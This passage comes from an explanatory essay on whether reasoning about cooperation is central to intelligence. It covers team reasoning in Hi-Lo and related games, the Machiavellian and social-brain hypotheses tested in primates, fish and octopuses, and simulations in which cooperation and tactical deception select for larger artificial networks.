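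When there is one banana, players use the token to mark it. When both players know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, they typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, so that the second player can safely open the other two boxes. They do this without discussion, even with a new anonymous partner in every round. They switch much less often if the second player doesn't know how many bananas there are. If both know that only one box can be opened, they usually go back to marking a banana.

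Virtual bargaining gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, since players who could discuss the game would agree on High. Gold and Colman object that an imaginary agreement doesn't bind anyone, so it gives Dana no reason to expect Ben to keep to it. This is fair, but team reasoning has a similar gap. It leads players to choose High only if they both think of themselves as a group and know this about each other, and the theory assumes both conditions.

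Even a real conversation doesn't always help. In a game devised by the mathematician Robert Aumann, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. Whichever animal a hunter plans to hunt, he gains if the other hunts the stag. He would therefore promise to hunt the stag either way, so the other learns nothing from the promise.

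### Testing the theory

The main rival explanation, level-k reasoning, assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player chooses High because it is worth more against a random choice, and players at higher levels choose High in reply. Team reasoning also predicts High, so the students' choices in Bardsley's experiment can't distinguish between the two theories.

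Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, therefore used a riskier game with 44 participants in Amsterdam. Each member of a pair picked a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers matched, both players won that many units of money. Otherwise, both lost the larger of the two numbers. The best outcome for the pair is for both to pick 10, but picking 10 against someone who chooses at random has an expected loss of 8 units. The best numbers against a random choice are 2 and 3, each with an expected loss of 5.2 units.

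In this game, 64 per cent chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. The same people also played a version in which they were told that a computer would pick their partner's number at random, and only about 14 per cent chose 10. They evidently treated a human partner differently from a random one, as team reasoning predicts and level-k reasoning doesn't. But they also replied poorly to random choices. The most common choice in that version was 1, and only 11 per cent chose 2 or 3. Level-k reasoning may therefore fail partly because people are poor at working out best replies.

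In a second experiment, with 90 people, Bardsley and Ule made the team answer, the number that was best for the pair, harder to find. In one version, matching on a prime number paid its full value and matching on any other number paid half its value, so the team answer was 7. In each of the three versions, between 46 and 50 per cent of people chose the team answer, although it was a different number each time.

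Other results are less favourable. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one strongly supporting team reasoning and the other supporting a level-k type of theory. In a typical game, two players each chose one of five options. Matching on any of the first four paid 10 each, and matching on the fifth paid 9 each. Nothing useful distinguished the first four, so two players aiming for 10 would match only a quarter of the time and get 2.5 each on average. The team therefore does best if both choose the fifth option. According to *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017), large majorities in Amsterdam chose it, but participants in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often.

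Unequal payoffs also seem to discourage team reasoning. Faillo and his co-authors describe a study in which pairs of players tried to pick the same slice of a pie. Two slices looked alike and the third was a different colour. When each of the similar slices paid 6 to one player and 5 to the other, and the odd one paid 5 each, 90 per cent chose the odd one. When the similar slices paid 6 and 7, and the odd one paid 7 to one player and 5 to the other, only 7 per cent chose it. It was still the best choice for the pair, because a sure total of 12 is better than an even chance of 13. After testing 18 games of their own, they concluded that no single theory explains how people coordinate. People seem to use team reasoning in some games and something like level-k reasoning in others.

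### Rules and habits

A sceptic might say that people choose High out of habit or because they follow a rule, so explaining their choice doesn't require a group agent. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed such a rule, payoff dominance, under which rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Habit is at least as plausible an explanation, since most people are used to meeting friends in the nicer of two places.

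Gold and Colman reply that the rule only restates what needs explaining. Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later abandoned it. A habit could explain why people choose High, but not why they are right to. It also doesn't easily explain their behaviour in unfamiliar games, where they have no habit to follow, such as choosing 7 when prime numbers pay double or marking scorpions when there are two bananas.

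If the sceptic answers that people have a more general habit of looking for what is best for everyone involved and doing their part, that habit is team reasoning under another name. The remaining disagreement is about whether a pair of people can literally be an agent. That doesn't affect the definition claim, which depends on whether a mind can work out what a group should do.

### What a mind without team reasoning would lack

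Hi-Lo is probably the strongest support for the definition claim. Someone who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may understand the situation perfectly and want the extra point, but Hi-Lo offers no such gain. A player who can find no reason to prefer High has failed to understand something that almost every human understands at once. Chater goes further and argues that intelligence is "inherently social", because no single mind could produce language, science and institutions. That describes human achievements well, but it doesn't show that a solitary mind couldn't be intelligent.

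The support from Hi-Lo has limits too. A mind that could only calculate best replies would still choose High if it had seen the results of Bardsley's experiment, because 54 out of 56 is far above the one third needed to make High the better choice. It could also choose High by assuming that other players pick at random. It would be unable to decide only if it met another fully rational stranger and had no experience to go on. This is a real gap in its reasoning, but perhaps too small to disqualify it from general intelligence. Hi-Lo also involves no conflict of interest, so a mind could solve it easily and still not know how to divide housework fairly.

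The argument also doesn't show that an intelligent agent must think of itself as part of a group. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can prove this from the idea of choosing effective means to one's goals, because such reasoning must start with an agent that already has goals. Gauthier, who later defended something close to team reasoning, admitted that he had no such proof. A selfish player who defects may be open to moral criticism but hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

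The theory gives less support to the origin claim. Bacharach suggested that our ancestors faced so many kinds of game that a single method which worked in most of them would have saved mental effort. Gold treats this as one of several ways team reasoning could have evolved, and doesn't think the theory depends on any of them. Chater, drawing on developmental research, says the ability seems to appear in a child's first year or two and that other apes may lack it.

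Someone who can work out the team's answer can also use it to exploit those who follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a team reasoner who cooperates gets 6 against another team reasoner and 0 against anyone else, so her expected payoff is 6w. A player who defects gets 7 against a team reasoner and 4 against anyone else, for an expected payoff of 4 + 3w.

| Chance that the other player is a team reasoner (w) | Cooperator's expected payoff | Defector's expected payoff |
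|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 4 in 5 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Certain | 6 | 7 |

The defector does better in every row, and does best when everyone else is loyal. To take advantage of this, he has to recognise which games lead other people to think as a group and predict what they will then do. Bacharach's theory doesn't easily accommodate such a person, because Bacharach often wrote as though people who reason individually don't see the group's point of view at all. Gold distinguishes noticing that a situation could be a problem for "us" from being motivated to act on it. On that view, a player can follow the team's reasoning to its conclusion without wanting to do his part.

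Sugden's team reasoners are harder to exploit because they won't cooperate without assurance. But they may accept promises or a long record of good behaviour as assurance, and a patient cheat can provide both.

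## Humphrey's social account of intellect and its tests in animal brains

A patient cheat and a loyal partner both need to understand the people they deal with. If the same was true of our ancestors, living in groups could have favoured intelligence whether they mostly helped or mostly exploited one another. In 1976, Humphrey proposed a theory of this kind to solve a puzzle about apes.

### Apes that seem cleverer than they need to be

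Apes in laboratories can solve problems that require reasoning, but Humphrey had never heard of a wild ape using this ability to the full on a practical problem. He spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and thought they led by far the simplest lives of any animal in the forest. Food was plentiful, predators were few, and the gorillas did little but eat, sleep and play. Natural selection tends to reduce abilities that an animal doesn't use, so he looked for a less obvious problem that apes need their intelligence to solve.

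Although tool use was the obvious candidate, chimpanzees' fishing for termites with sticks seemed to need only the lower of the two levels of intelligence that Humphrey distinguished. At the low level, an animal expects something to happen because it has happened before in similar circumstances. At the high level, which he called creative, it works out what must follow from a combination of events that it hasn't met before. When the researcher Geza Teleki tried termite fishing, he couldn't work out in advance which probe to use, where to insert it or how to move it. He had to learn by trial and error, or by copying an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. Humphrey suggested that technology could replace intelligence, because an animal that can copy a technique doesn't have to invent it.

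To copy others, however, a young ape needs years of protection and older animals to learn from, so it depends on a stable group of several generations. Humphrey therefore proposed that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together".

A weakness of the argument is that, as Humphrey acknowledged, the gorillas' food was easy to gather only because they knew where to find it, and learning this may take more thought than an observer can see.

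### Preserving the group and outwitting its members

A group of this kind has to tolerate members who are young, injured or weak, and share with them. When food or mates are scarce, the animals stop tolerating each other and quarrel. The two benefits that Humphrey described, preserving the group and outmanoeuvring its members, then conflict, because an animal has to look after its own interests without destroying the arrangement it depends on. Dana is in the same position in her shared kitchen, where skipping a turn benefits her only while the others keep to the rota. Humphrey's theory therefore included both cooperation and exploitation from the start.

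Humphrey compared social life to chess, because each animal has to plan for the responses of another animal that is also planning. If each has three options per turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 81 sequences of moves. A chess player can see the whole board, but a monkey has to judge its position from ambiguous evidence that its own behaviour keeps changing.

Humphrey also thought that this competition would keep raising intelligence. A monkey's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if cleverer animals outwit the others and leave more offspring, the next generation is cleverer on average, and an animal needs still more intelligence to get ahead. Fruit trees don't become harder to find as monkeys get better at looking for them. He expected the process to stop when social life took up too much time, because an animal that socialises all morning has to be twice as productive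 in the afternoon.

This self-reinforcing contest depends on outwitting others. Skill at keeping the peace could also spread if it left an animal with more offspring, but it wouldn't necessarily make life harder for the rest of the group, so there is less reason to expect it to escalate. In Humphrey's theory, competition explains more of the continuing growth in intelligence than cooperation does, though cooperation explains why the group exists and why its members can't exploit one another without limit.

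The comparison with chess fails because a chess player wants only to win, while social animals also feel sympathy. Humphrey thought that sympathy, and the morality that grows out of it, probably benefited the animals that had it, but he admitted that nobody had worked out how in detail. His theory therefore explains why an ape can predict what its companions will do, but it doesn't explain why the ape would care about them.

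### How the theory became "Machiavellian"

Others had already suggested that social life made primates intelligent. Michael Chance and Allan Mead proposed something similar in 1953, impressed by the social manoeuvres of male baboons. In 1966, Alison Jolly described lemurs that had a rich social life but little skill with objects. She suggested that primates might have become intelligent because they lived in complex societies, whereas most people assumed that intelligence had made those societies possible. Humphrey acknowledged in a postscript to his essay that her paper had anticipated several of his points.

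In 1988, the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted all three papers, along with newer studies, in a book called *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The title shifted attention from holding society together to outwitting its members. The book had chapters on collective action and alliances, but Byrne and Whiten's own research was on tactical deception, in which an animal uses ordinary behaviour to mislead another to its own advantage. They called deception "a particularly sensitive yardstick" for this kind of intelligence. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018) write in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On* that people commonly mistake the theory for one only about competition.

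Byrne rejected that reading in 2018, in his *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*. Machiavelli advised princes to be friendly, kind and generous only as long as it benefited them, and Byrne meant the label to cover friendship, reconciliation and alliances as much as deceit. Monkeys groom unrelated animals that later help them in fights, and after a quarrel they often make friendly overtures to repair a valuable relationship. They can also be devious. A young monkey that sees an adult keeping good food to itself may scream so that its high-ranking mother drives the adult away, leaving the food for the youngster.

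Byrne holds that in all these cases the eventual benefit goes to the animal or its relatives, even if the behaviour itself is generous. He is therefore wary of the milder name "social intelligence", which may lead people to forget the selfish benefit. He also distinguishes the theory from Machiavellianism, the psychologists' term for a manipulative personality.

Some behaviour is neither cooperative nor deceptive. Hopper and colleagues describe a study at a chimpanzee sanctuary in Zambia with a juice fountain that worked only while somebody pressed buttons three metres away, so no chimpanzee could press and drink at the same time. Bobby, a 24-year-old male, forced two youngsters aged six and four to press the buttons while he drank. He had to understand what the youngsters could do for him, but he did not need to trick them or give them anything in return.

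### Group size, deception and the neocortex

Humphrey saw that his theory could be tested by checking whether species with more complex societies are more intelligent, but he also saw that there was no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence. Wolves seemed to have complex societies but not the intelligence to match, while orang-utans seemed intelligent despite lacking complex societies.

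In 1992, the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar used average group size and the neocortex ratio as easier-to-measure substitutes for a species' social complexity and intelligence. The neocortex ratio is the size of the neocortex, a part of the brain involved in learning, memory and processing information, divided by the size of the rest of the brain. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, by one of Dunbar's later critics, reports that he found higher neocortex ratios in primates living in larger groups, while the amount of fruit in their diet made no difference. This became the main evidence for the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains to cope with complex social lives.

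Byrne and Nadia Corp studied deception instead in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). They used reports of deception that many primatologists had made over years of study, as the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* explains. National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys* reports that, across 18 species from all the major branches of primates, those with a larger neocortex deceived one another more often. Bush babies and lemurs were among the least deceptive species, and macaques and great apes among the most, according to a New Scientist report archived by ibiblio (2004).

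Byrne told New Scientist that he would have expected the same result for cooperative skill if he and Corp could have measured it. "Cooperation and outwitting are not opposed", he said, because both depend on social subtlety. He was guessing, but *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* later analysed the same kind of records and linked cooperation with deception.

The result is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it might seem. Byrne thinks that animals could have learned most of the recorded tricks from coincidences. The young monkey may once have screamed in real distress, then found the food unguarded and tried screaming again. To learn this way, it would need a good memory and detailed knowledge of who outranks whom, but it wouldn't need to know that it was creating a false belief.

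### Diet or company

Comparisons of mating systems created a problem for the social brain hypothesis. One study found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and another found them in species where both sexes have several partners. Each team said its result supported the hypothesis, since either system can seem the more socially demanding.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with many more species and a more recent family tree. The family tree matters because related species aren't independent evidence. If ten closely related monkey species all have large brains and live in large groups, they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, and should then count as closer to one example than ten.

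After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size, but mating system and group size did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. One possible reason is that fruit grows in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may require more intelligence. Another is that fruit provides more energy than leaves, so animals that eat it can more easily meet the energy needs of a large brain.

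Dunbar bases his reply on the second reason. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) argues that studies like this one tested what limits brain size, not what causes it to increase. A family's income may predict the size of its house better than the number of children does, even if the family moved because it had more children. Similarly, he thinks that predators drove primates into larger groups, that larger groups required larger brains, and that primates could grow those brains only if they ate richer food.

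His main evidence comes from pairs of living species. For each pair, he calculated how far the difference in brain size departed from what their body sizes would predict, and compared this with differences in group size and diet. The correlation was 0.61 for group size and 0.42 for the share of fruit in the diet. Squared, these figures mean that group size and fruit, taken separately, account for about 37 and 17 per cent of the variation. He then tested six possible causal sequences linking group size, brain size and body size. Only the sequence from larger groups to larger brains to larger bodies had significant support.

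This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The six sequences left out diet, so they can't show whether larger groups or fruit-eating came first. Dunbar relies on earlier studies for that. The data on group size and diet also come only from living species, whose brains, groups and diets have been changing together for millions of years.

In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges*, Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024) found signs of both influences in two regions measured in 31 brains from 16 species. They chose the frontal pole, which helps animals monitor their own thinking and may support theory of mind, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory. They used the distance a species travels each day as a proxy for how hard it is to find food, and population density as a proxy for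 how demanding its social life is. The table gives the strength of each relationship on a common scale, after allowing for body mass and the other factor.

| | Daily distance travelled | Population density |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Frontal pole | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.35 | 0.30 (not significant) |

Population density mattered most for the frontal pole, as expected if that region helps with social reasoning. But the difference between 0.38 and 0.30 is small for a sample of 16 species, and the frontal pole result was no longer significant when Bouret and colleagues left out any one of three particular species. The sizes of both regions also tracked whole-brain size almost exactly, and once the researchers controlled for this, neither distance nor density had any separate effect. It seems safer to conclude that foraging and social life both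 matter than to assign each its own part of the brain.

### Why brain size is a poor measure of intelligence

These studies all use brain measurements as a proxy for intelligence, but they don't all use the same measurement. Larger animals generally have larger brains, so researchers often compare a species' brain with the size expected for its body. If a small monkey has a 20-gram brain instead of the expected 10 grams, and an ape has a 400-gram brain instead of the expected 200, both brains are twice the expected size. But the monkey has 10 extra grams of brain tissue and the ape has 200.

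Byrne argues that relative brain size mainly shows how much a species has given up for an organ that uses a lot of energy. He thinks an animal's potential for reasoning depends more on its total number of neurons and the connections between them. Lefebvre (2012) also notes that primate research has raised the possibility that absolute measures are more relevant. Neither measure fully isolates the capacity for reasoning, because brains also regulate the body and process sights and sounds, and nobody knows how much tissue to subtract for these functions.

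Group size is an equally rough measure of social life. A thousand antelope may graze together without knowing one another, while ten monkeys may keep track of friends, relatives and old quarrels. Byrne therefore expects brain size to be related to group size only in species whose members know one another as individuals and stay together for a long time. Even some of these species don't fit, since in a comparison of 61 woodpecker species cited by Hopper and colleagues, those that lived in groups had smaller brains for their size than solitary ones.

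Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing what animals can do. In a study of Australian magpies that Byrne discusses, birds from larger groups learned better, and the better learners tended to reproduce more successfully. Differences between apes and monkeys are harder for the social theory to explain. There is growing evidence that all the great apes have some theory of mind, but they don't live in larger groups than monkeys do. Some researchers answer that chimpanzees face a special difficulty because their groups keep splitting up and re-forming. But spider monkeys live this way too and have shown no sign of theory of mind, while gorillas usually stay together and seem to have as much of it as other apes. Byrne thinks apes differ from monkeys most clearly in their technical skill at getting and preparing food. He concludes that the social theory can't fully explain animal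 intelligence.

### Sociable fish and solitary octopuses

Comparing two populations of one species removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, studied a small cichlid fish that lives in empty shells on the bed of Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells lie close together, and each fish had about six neighbours within half a metre. At another, 14 kilometres away, the shells are usually more than ten metres apart, and most fish had only a breeding partner nearby.

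Fish at the crowded site interacted almost seven times as often as those at the sparse site, but fed at about the same rate. The researchers then measured the brains of 19 other fish from the crowded site and 24 from the sparse one. A fish of average weight had a brain about 17 per cent larger at the crowded site. The telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain.

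This supports the social brain hypothesis, but the study compared only two sites, which could differ in ways nobody measured. Fish brains also change considerably in response to their surroundings, so the crowded fish may have grown larger brains during their lives rather than evolved them. Ma and colleagues counted biting, submission and friendly approaches together as social behaviour, so their results can't show whether cooperation or conflict accounted for the larger brains. They also didn't test whether the fish with larger brains were more intelligent.

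Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates for their size, and some use tools, solve problems and even play. Yet most live alone, many eat their own kind, and parents often die after breeding once, so the young have little chance to learn from them. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species. Species living on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water, and shallow-water species had larger brains than deep-water ones. Shallow seafloors generally offer more food and more varied life. Sociable species didn't have larger brains than solitary ones, and if anything their brains were smaller.

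The main analysis measured social life crudely, sorting species only into solitary and gregarious. Even so, octopuses show that an animal can evolve a large brain and flexible behaviour without a complex society, though society may still have mattered for primates. Basava and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, which found a positive relationship between social life and cognition overall. Most of the animals in it were mammals and birds.

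### Tolerant and despotic macaques

None of these comparisons can separate the effects of cooperation from those of competition. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tried to separate them by testing 40 Barbary macaques and 60 rhesus macaques. The two species are closely related and live in similar groups, but rhesus macaques have a steeper hierarchy and fight more fiercely, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant and form more alliances. The Barbary macaques should therefore do better if cooperation drives the evolution of social understanding, and the rhesus macaques should do better if competition drives it.

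In one test, an experimenter looked up or down to see whether the monkey would follow her gaze. In another, she watched a piece of fruit move into one of two boxes, then reached into either that box or the empty one. A monkey that expects people to act on what they have seen should be surprised when she reaches into the empty box, and so look for longer. On average, the monkeys looked for 4.0 seconds when she reached into the empty box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the one with the fruit. A third test used a similar method to check whether the monkeys expected her to keep reaching for the same object after it had moved.

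The two species performed similarly on each test. Barbary macaques were more likely to pass all three (35 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of rhesus macaques), but the species did not differ on a combined score. Schwob and colleagues conclude that the same abilities may be useful for both cooperation and competition. For example, a rhesus macaque might use its knowledge of what another has seen to get to food first, and a Barbary macaque might use its understanding of another's intentions to arrange grooming.

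This fits Humphrey's theory, but a simpler explanation is that the two species may have inherited these abilities from a common ancestor and kept them. In that case, their present societies are weak evidence about why the abilities evolved. The study shows that a more despotic way of life hasn't noticeably reduced the rhesus macaques' ability to understand others.

### General ability or a social skill

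Even if social life made primates cleverer, it might have made them cleverer only about one another. Natural selection often produces specialised abilities, such as an excellent memory for places in animals that store food. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, explain why general ability is harder to account for. A specialised ability solves a recurring problem quickly and reliably, whereas a general one may need more brain tissue, and an animal has to learn slowly how to use it, with no guarantee of learning anything useful.

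People nevertheless seem to have a general mental ability. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called g, typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in people's scores. Burkart and colleagues find increasing evidence of a similar pattern in mice and primates, although most primate studies are too small to be conclusive.

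They think the best explanation is cultural. Young animals learn many of the skills they need with the help of others, and general learning ability is more reliably useful to an animal with experienced companions than to one that has to discover everything alone. This supports a version of the origin claim, but it gives reasoning about cooperation only a small role. An ape that learns to open nuts by watching its mother benefits from company without having to work out what would be good for the group or how to outwit anyone in it.

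This account faces two objections. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) points out that social learning may reduce the need for individual intelligence, much as Humphrey said of termite fishing. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), Shuker, Barrett and colleagues object that g describes a pattern in test scores, not an ability that an animal has. Several separate processes could produce the same pattern, so finding it doesn't show that evolution favoured a single general ability.

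Direct evidence on the question is mixed. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 animals from six species. Lemurs from species with larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one, which suggests a specialised skill. Among the macaques, a monkey's score on one social test did not predict its score on another, although such brief tests may be too imprecise to reveal a connection. The magpie results suggest a more general ability, since birds from larger groups were better at learning overall.

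### How far the origin claim stands

Humphrey's claim about the origin of intellect is plausible for primates if it means only that social life helped make them more intelligent. Primates clearly use intelligence to manage their relationships, and several studies connect larger groups with larger brains or better learning. But the evidence doesn't show that social life was the main cause, and diet may have mattered as much or more. The claim is probably false for intelligent animals in general, because octopuses seem to have become intelligent while living mostly alone. The evidence is weaker still for cooperation, since almost every study measures how much company an animal has rather than how it behaves toward the others.

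Stronger evidence that intelligence evolved for dealing with other people still wouldn't show that reasoning about cooperation is part of the definition of intelligence, just as knowing that feathers once kept animals warm doesn't make warmth part of flight. Humphrey believed that this socially evolved intelligence later produced philosophy and science, so even on his account it works well on problems quite unlike the ones that shaped it.

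Humphrey also thought that people's social past leads them into mistakes. They expect the world to respond as a partner would, so they bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice. A gambler who keeps losing on red continues to bet on it, as though persistence might eventually persuade the roulette wheel. A mind that had always lived alone would probably be very bad at living with others, but it might be less likely to make the gambler's mistake.

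## Simulated populations in which cooperation selects for intelligence and deceit

Unlike comparisons between living species, simulations can isolate the effect of cooperation. Researchers can start with very simple players whose only problem is whether to cooperate, and see whether they become more complex over the generations. McNally and colleagues built such a simulation in 2012. In 2013, two of them published a model in which some players can hide their cheating.

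### Networks that pay for their neurons

Each player in the 2012 simulation was a small artificial neural network, a set of connected units, or neurons, that calculates output numbers from input numbers. After every round of a game, the network received its own payoff and its partner's, and calculated the probability that it would cooperate in the next round. Between the inputs and the output, it could have up to ten neurons for calculation and ten for memory. Each memory neuron stored the last value of a calculating neuron and returned it in the next round, so information about earlier rounds could build up. A network with neither kind of neuron repeated its first move in every round.

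McNally and colleagues measured a player's intelligence by the number of these neurons, much as biologists use brain measurements. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, so evolution shouldn't enlarge a brain that brings no benefit. To reflect this, they defined a player's fitness as its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its neurons.

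Each population had 50 players that each played a repeated game against all the others. Fitter players were more likely to reproduce. Each offspring inherited its parent's network with random changes, which sometimes added or removed a neuron. Each simulation ran for 50,000 generations, and there were ten simulations for each of two games.

One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 1 used earlier. The other was the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. If either digs, both can get home, but each would rather sit in the car while the other does the work.

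| | Other driver digs | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Wait | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

The order of payoffs is T > R > S > P, so the worst result for a driver is that nobody digs. A driver does better to dig if the other waits (2 rather than 1) and to wait if the other digs (8 rather than 5). In a population of 50, the two choices give the same average payoff when 23 per cent of players dig. Some cooperation therefore survives even if each pair meets only once, whereas none survives in a single prisoner's dilemma.

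### Why intelligence rose with cooperation

Many networks came to behave like well-known strategies. Some resembled tit-for-tat, although they often retaliated only after two or more defections. Others resembled Pavlov, which repeats its last move if that move scored well and otherwise switches. Still others were false cooperators, which cooperated at first and then began to defect. All of these strategies need more neurons than always cooperating or always defecting.

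In each generation, McNally and colleagues checked whether players with more neurons were fitter. Extra neurons gave the greatest advantage when a population was moving towards cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma this happened as cooperation rose from zero, and in the snowdrift game when it was just above 23 per cent. A player gains nothing by telling its partners apart if they all defect, but once some of them cooperate, a player that can direct its cooperation towards them earns more than one that can't.

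This advantage doesn't last. As in populations that play tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators can spread once cooperation is common, and here they also avoid the fitness penalty of the neurons needed to judge partners. This lets players that always defect spread, along with more intelligent cheats such as false cooperators. Cooperation then falls, and the cycle starts again.

More intelligent populations were not more cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated somewhat less, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between average intelligence and the frequency of cooperation. In the snowdrift game the correlation was practically zero (0.009). In both games, however, cooperation varied more widely in the more intelligent populations and reached higher peaks.

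The negative correlation doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence reduced cooperation. Some of it may come from the stage of the cycle when unconditional cooperators are common, since such a population cooperates a lot but has few neurons. The payoffs may also help explain the result in the snowdrift game, where two drivers earn 10 between them whether one or both dig, so a second digger adds nothing to their total.

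Once some players were intelligent, others often benefited from being intelligent too. In the snowdrift game, extra neurons became more valuable as strategies like tit-for-tat and Pavlov spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, when less than half of moves were cooperative, extra neurons became more valuable as mostly uncooperative strategies spread, including some that responded to their partners. When cooperation was more common, they became more valuable as tit-for-tat and Pavlov spread, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.32. So in this game, intelligent cheats seem to have started the arms race in intelligence, and intelligent cooperators seem to have continued it.

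The simulation gives the origin claim some support. It shows that deciding when to cooperate can favour a larger brain despite its disadvantages, and that the escalation Humphrey expected can arise without being built into the rules. But the players had no other problems to solve, and needing to find fruit, for example, might have favoured extra neurons just as strongly. The simulation therefore shows that social life could have increased intelligence, not that it was the main cause.

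Another limitation, which McNally and colleagues acknowledge, is that counting neurons measures how complex a player's behaviour could be, not how wise it is. A network might use its memory to forgive an occasional defection or to choose the best moment to betray a partner, and both uses would count equally.

The same reasoning may explain why the most cooperative species tend to be either very simple, like microbes, or very intelligent, like humans. Among close relatives, evolution can favour cooperating with everyone, which requires no judgement. Unrelated animals usually need to be more selective about which others they cooperate with.

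### Other uses of memory

Memory does more for cooperation in some other simulations. In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, strategies that remembered the last two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma made up 61 per cent of the final population, and players cooperated about 81 per cent of the time. A longer memory helps when players sometimes make mistakes, because a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row won't start a cycle of retaliation over one accidental defection. This result may differ from the 2012 one partly because this study examined three two-round strategies chosen as forms of reciprocity, whereas McNally's networks could evolve any use for their memory, including false cooperation.

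*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in small populations. It tested how often a single player using one strategy could take over a population using another, and how well each strategy resisted replacement. Complex strategies with long memories often beat simpler ones. The strategies best at taking over were generally cooperative and didn't defect first, but retaliated when others did.

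The strategies that best resisted invasion used "handshakes", opening sequences of moves by which they recognised their own kind. One cooperated twice and then defected. If its partner did the same, it then cooperated for as long as the partner did. Another opened with one cooperation and two defections when it met a copy of itself, cooperated with the copy from then on, and defected against almost all other strategies. The researchers did not program these handshakes, which emerged when they used an evolutionary process to train strategies to take over populations. The strategies used the same memory of earlier moves to cooperate with their own kind and to defect against others.

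### When it pays to deceive

The 2013 model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* has three types of player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A conditional cooperator tries to cooperate only with others who cooperate. An honest defector never cooperates and doesn't hide it. A tactical deceiver never cooperates either, but gives up some of its payoff to hide this. Dana would be a tactical deceiver if she skipped the cleaning but wiped the counter just before Ben came home, so that he thought she had done it all. The minute she spent wiping would be what she gave up.

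Cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. Conditional cooperators make mistakes, and cooperate with an honest defector in a proportion s of rounds. A deceiver pays d, and its deception works with probability q. When it doesn't work, the cooperator may still cooperate by mistake, so a deceiver receives cooperation with probability

q + (1 − q)s = q + s − qs.

The average payoff also depends on how common each type is. If x, y and z are the shares of conditional cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors, the payoffs per round are:

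- Conditional cooperator: (b − c)x − c(q + s − qs)y − csz
- Tactical deceiver: b(q + s − qs)x − d
- Honest defector: bsx

Suppose that a single deceiver enters a population of conditional cooperators. Then x is almost 1, so the cooperators earn b − c each and the deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d. Deceivers can therefore invade when

b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

If b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the cooperators earn 1.0. When q is 0.8, a deceiver receives cooperation 84 per cent of the time and earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.1, or 1.16, so deceivers spread. When q is 0.5, it receives cooperation 60 per cent of the time and earns 0.8, so they don't. With these numbers, deceivers spread only if deception works more than two thirds of the time. An honest defector would earn only 0.3 in the same population, because cooperators usually recognise it.

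The inequality can also be written as c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s). The left side is what a deceiver saves by faking cooperation instead of providing it, and the right side is what it loses when others detect the deception. Deception is therefore most advantageous when real cooperation requires a much larger sacrifice than faking it.

### How deceit undermines itself

Deceivers do well only while there are cooperators to deceive. The table gives each type's payoff in three populations when q is 0.8.

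| Nearly everyone is a ... | Conditional cooperator earns | Deceiver earns | Honest defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 1.0 | 1.16 | 0.3 |
| Deceiver | −0.42 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Honest defector | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

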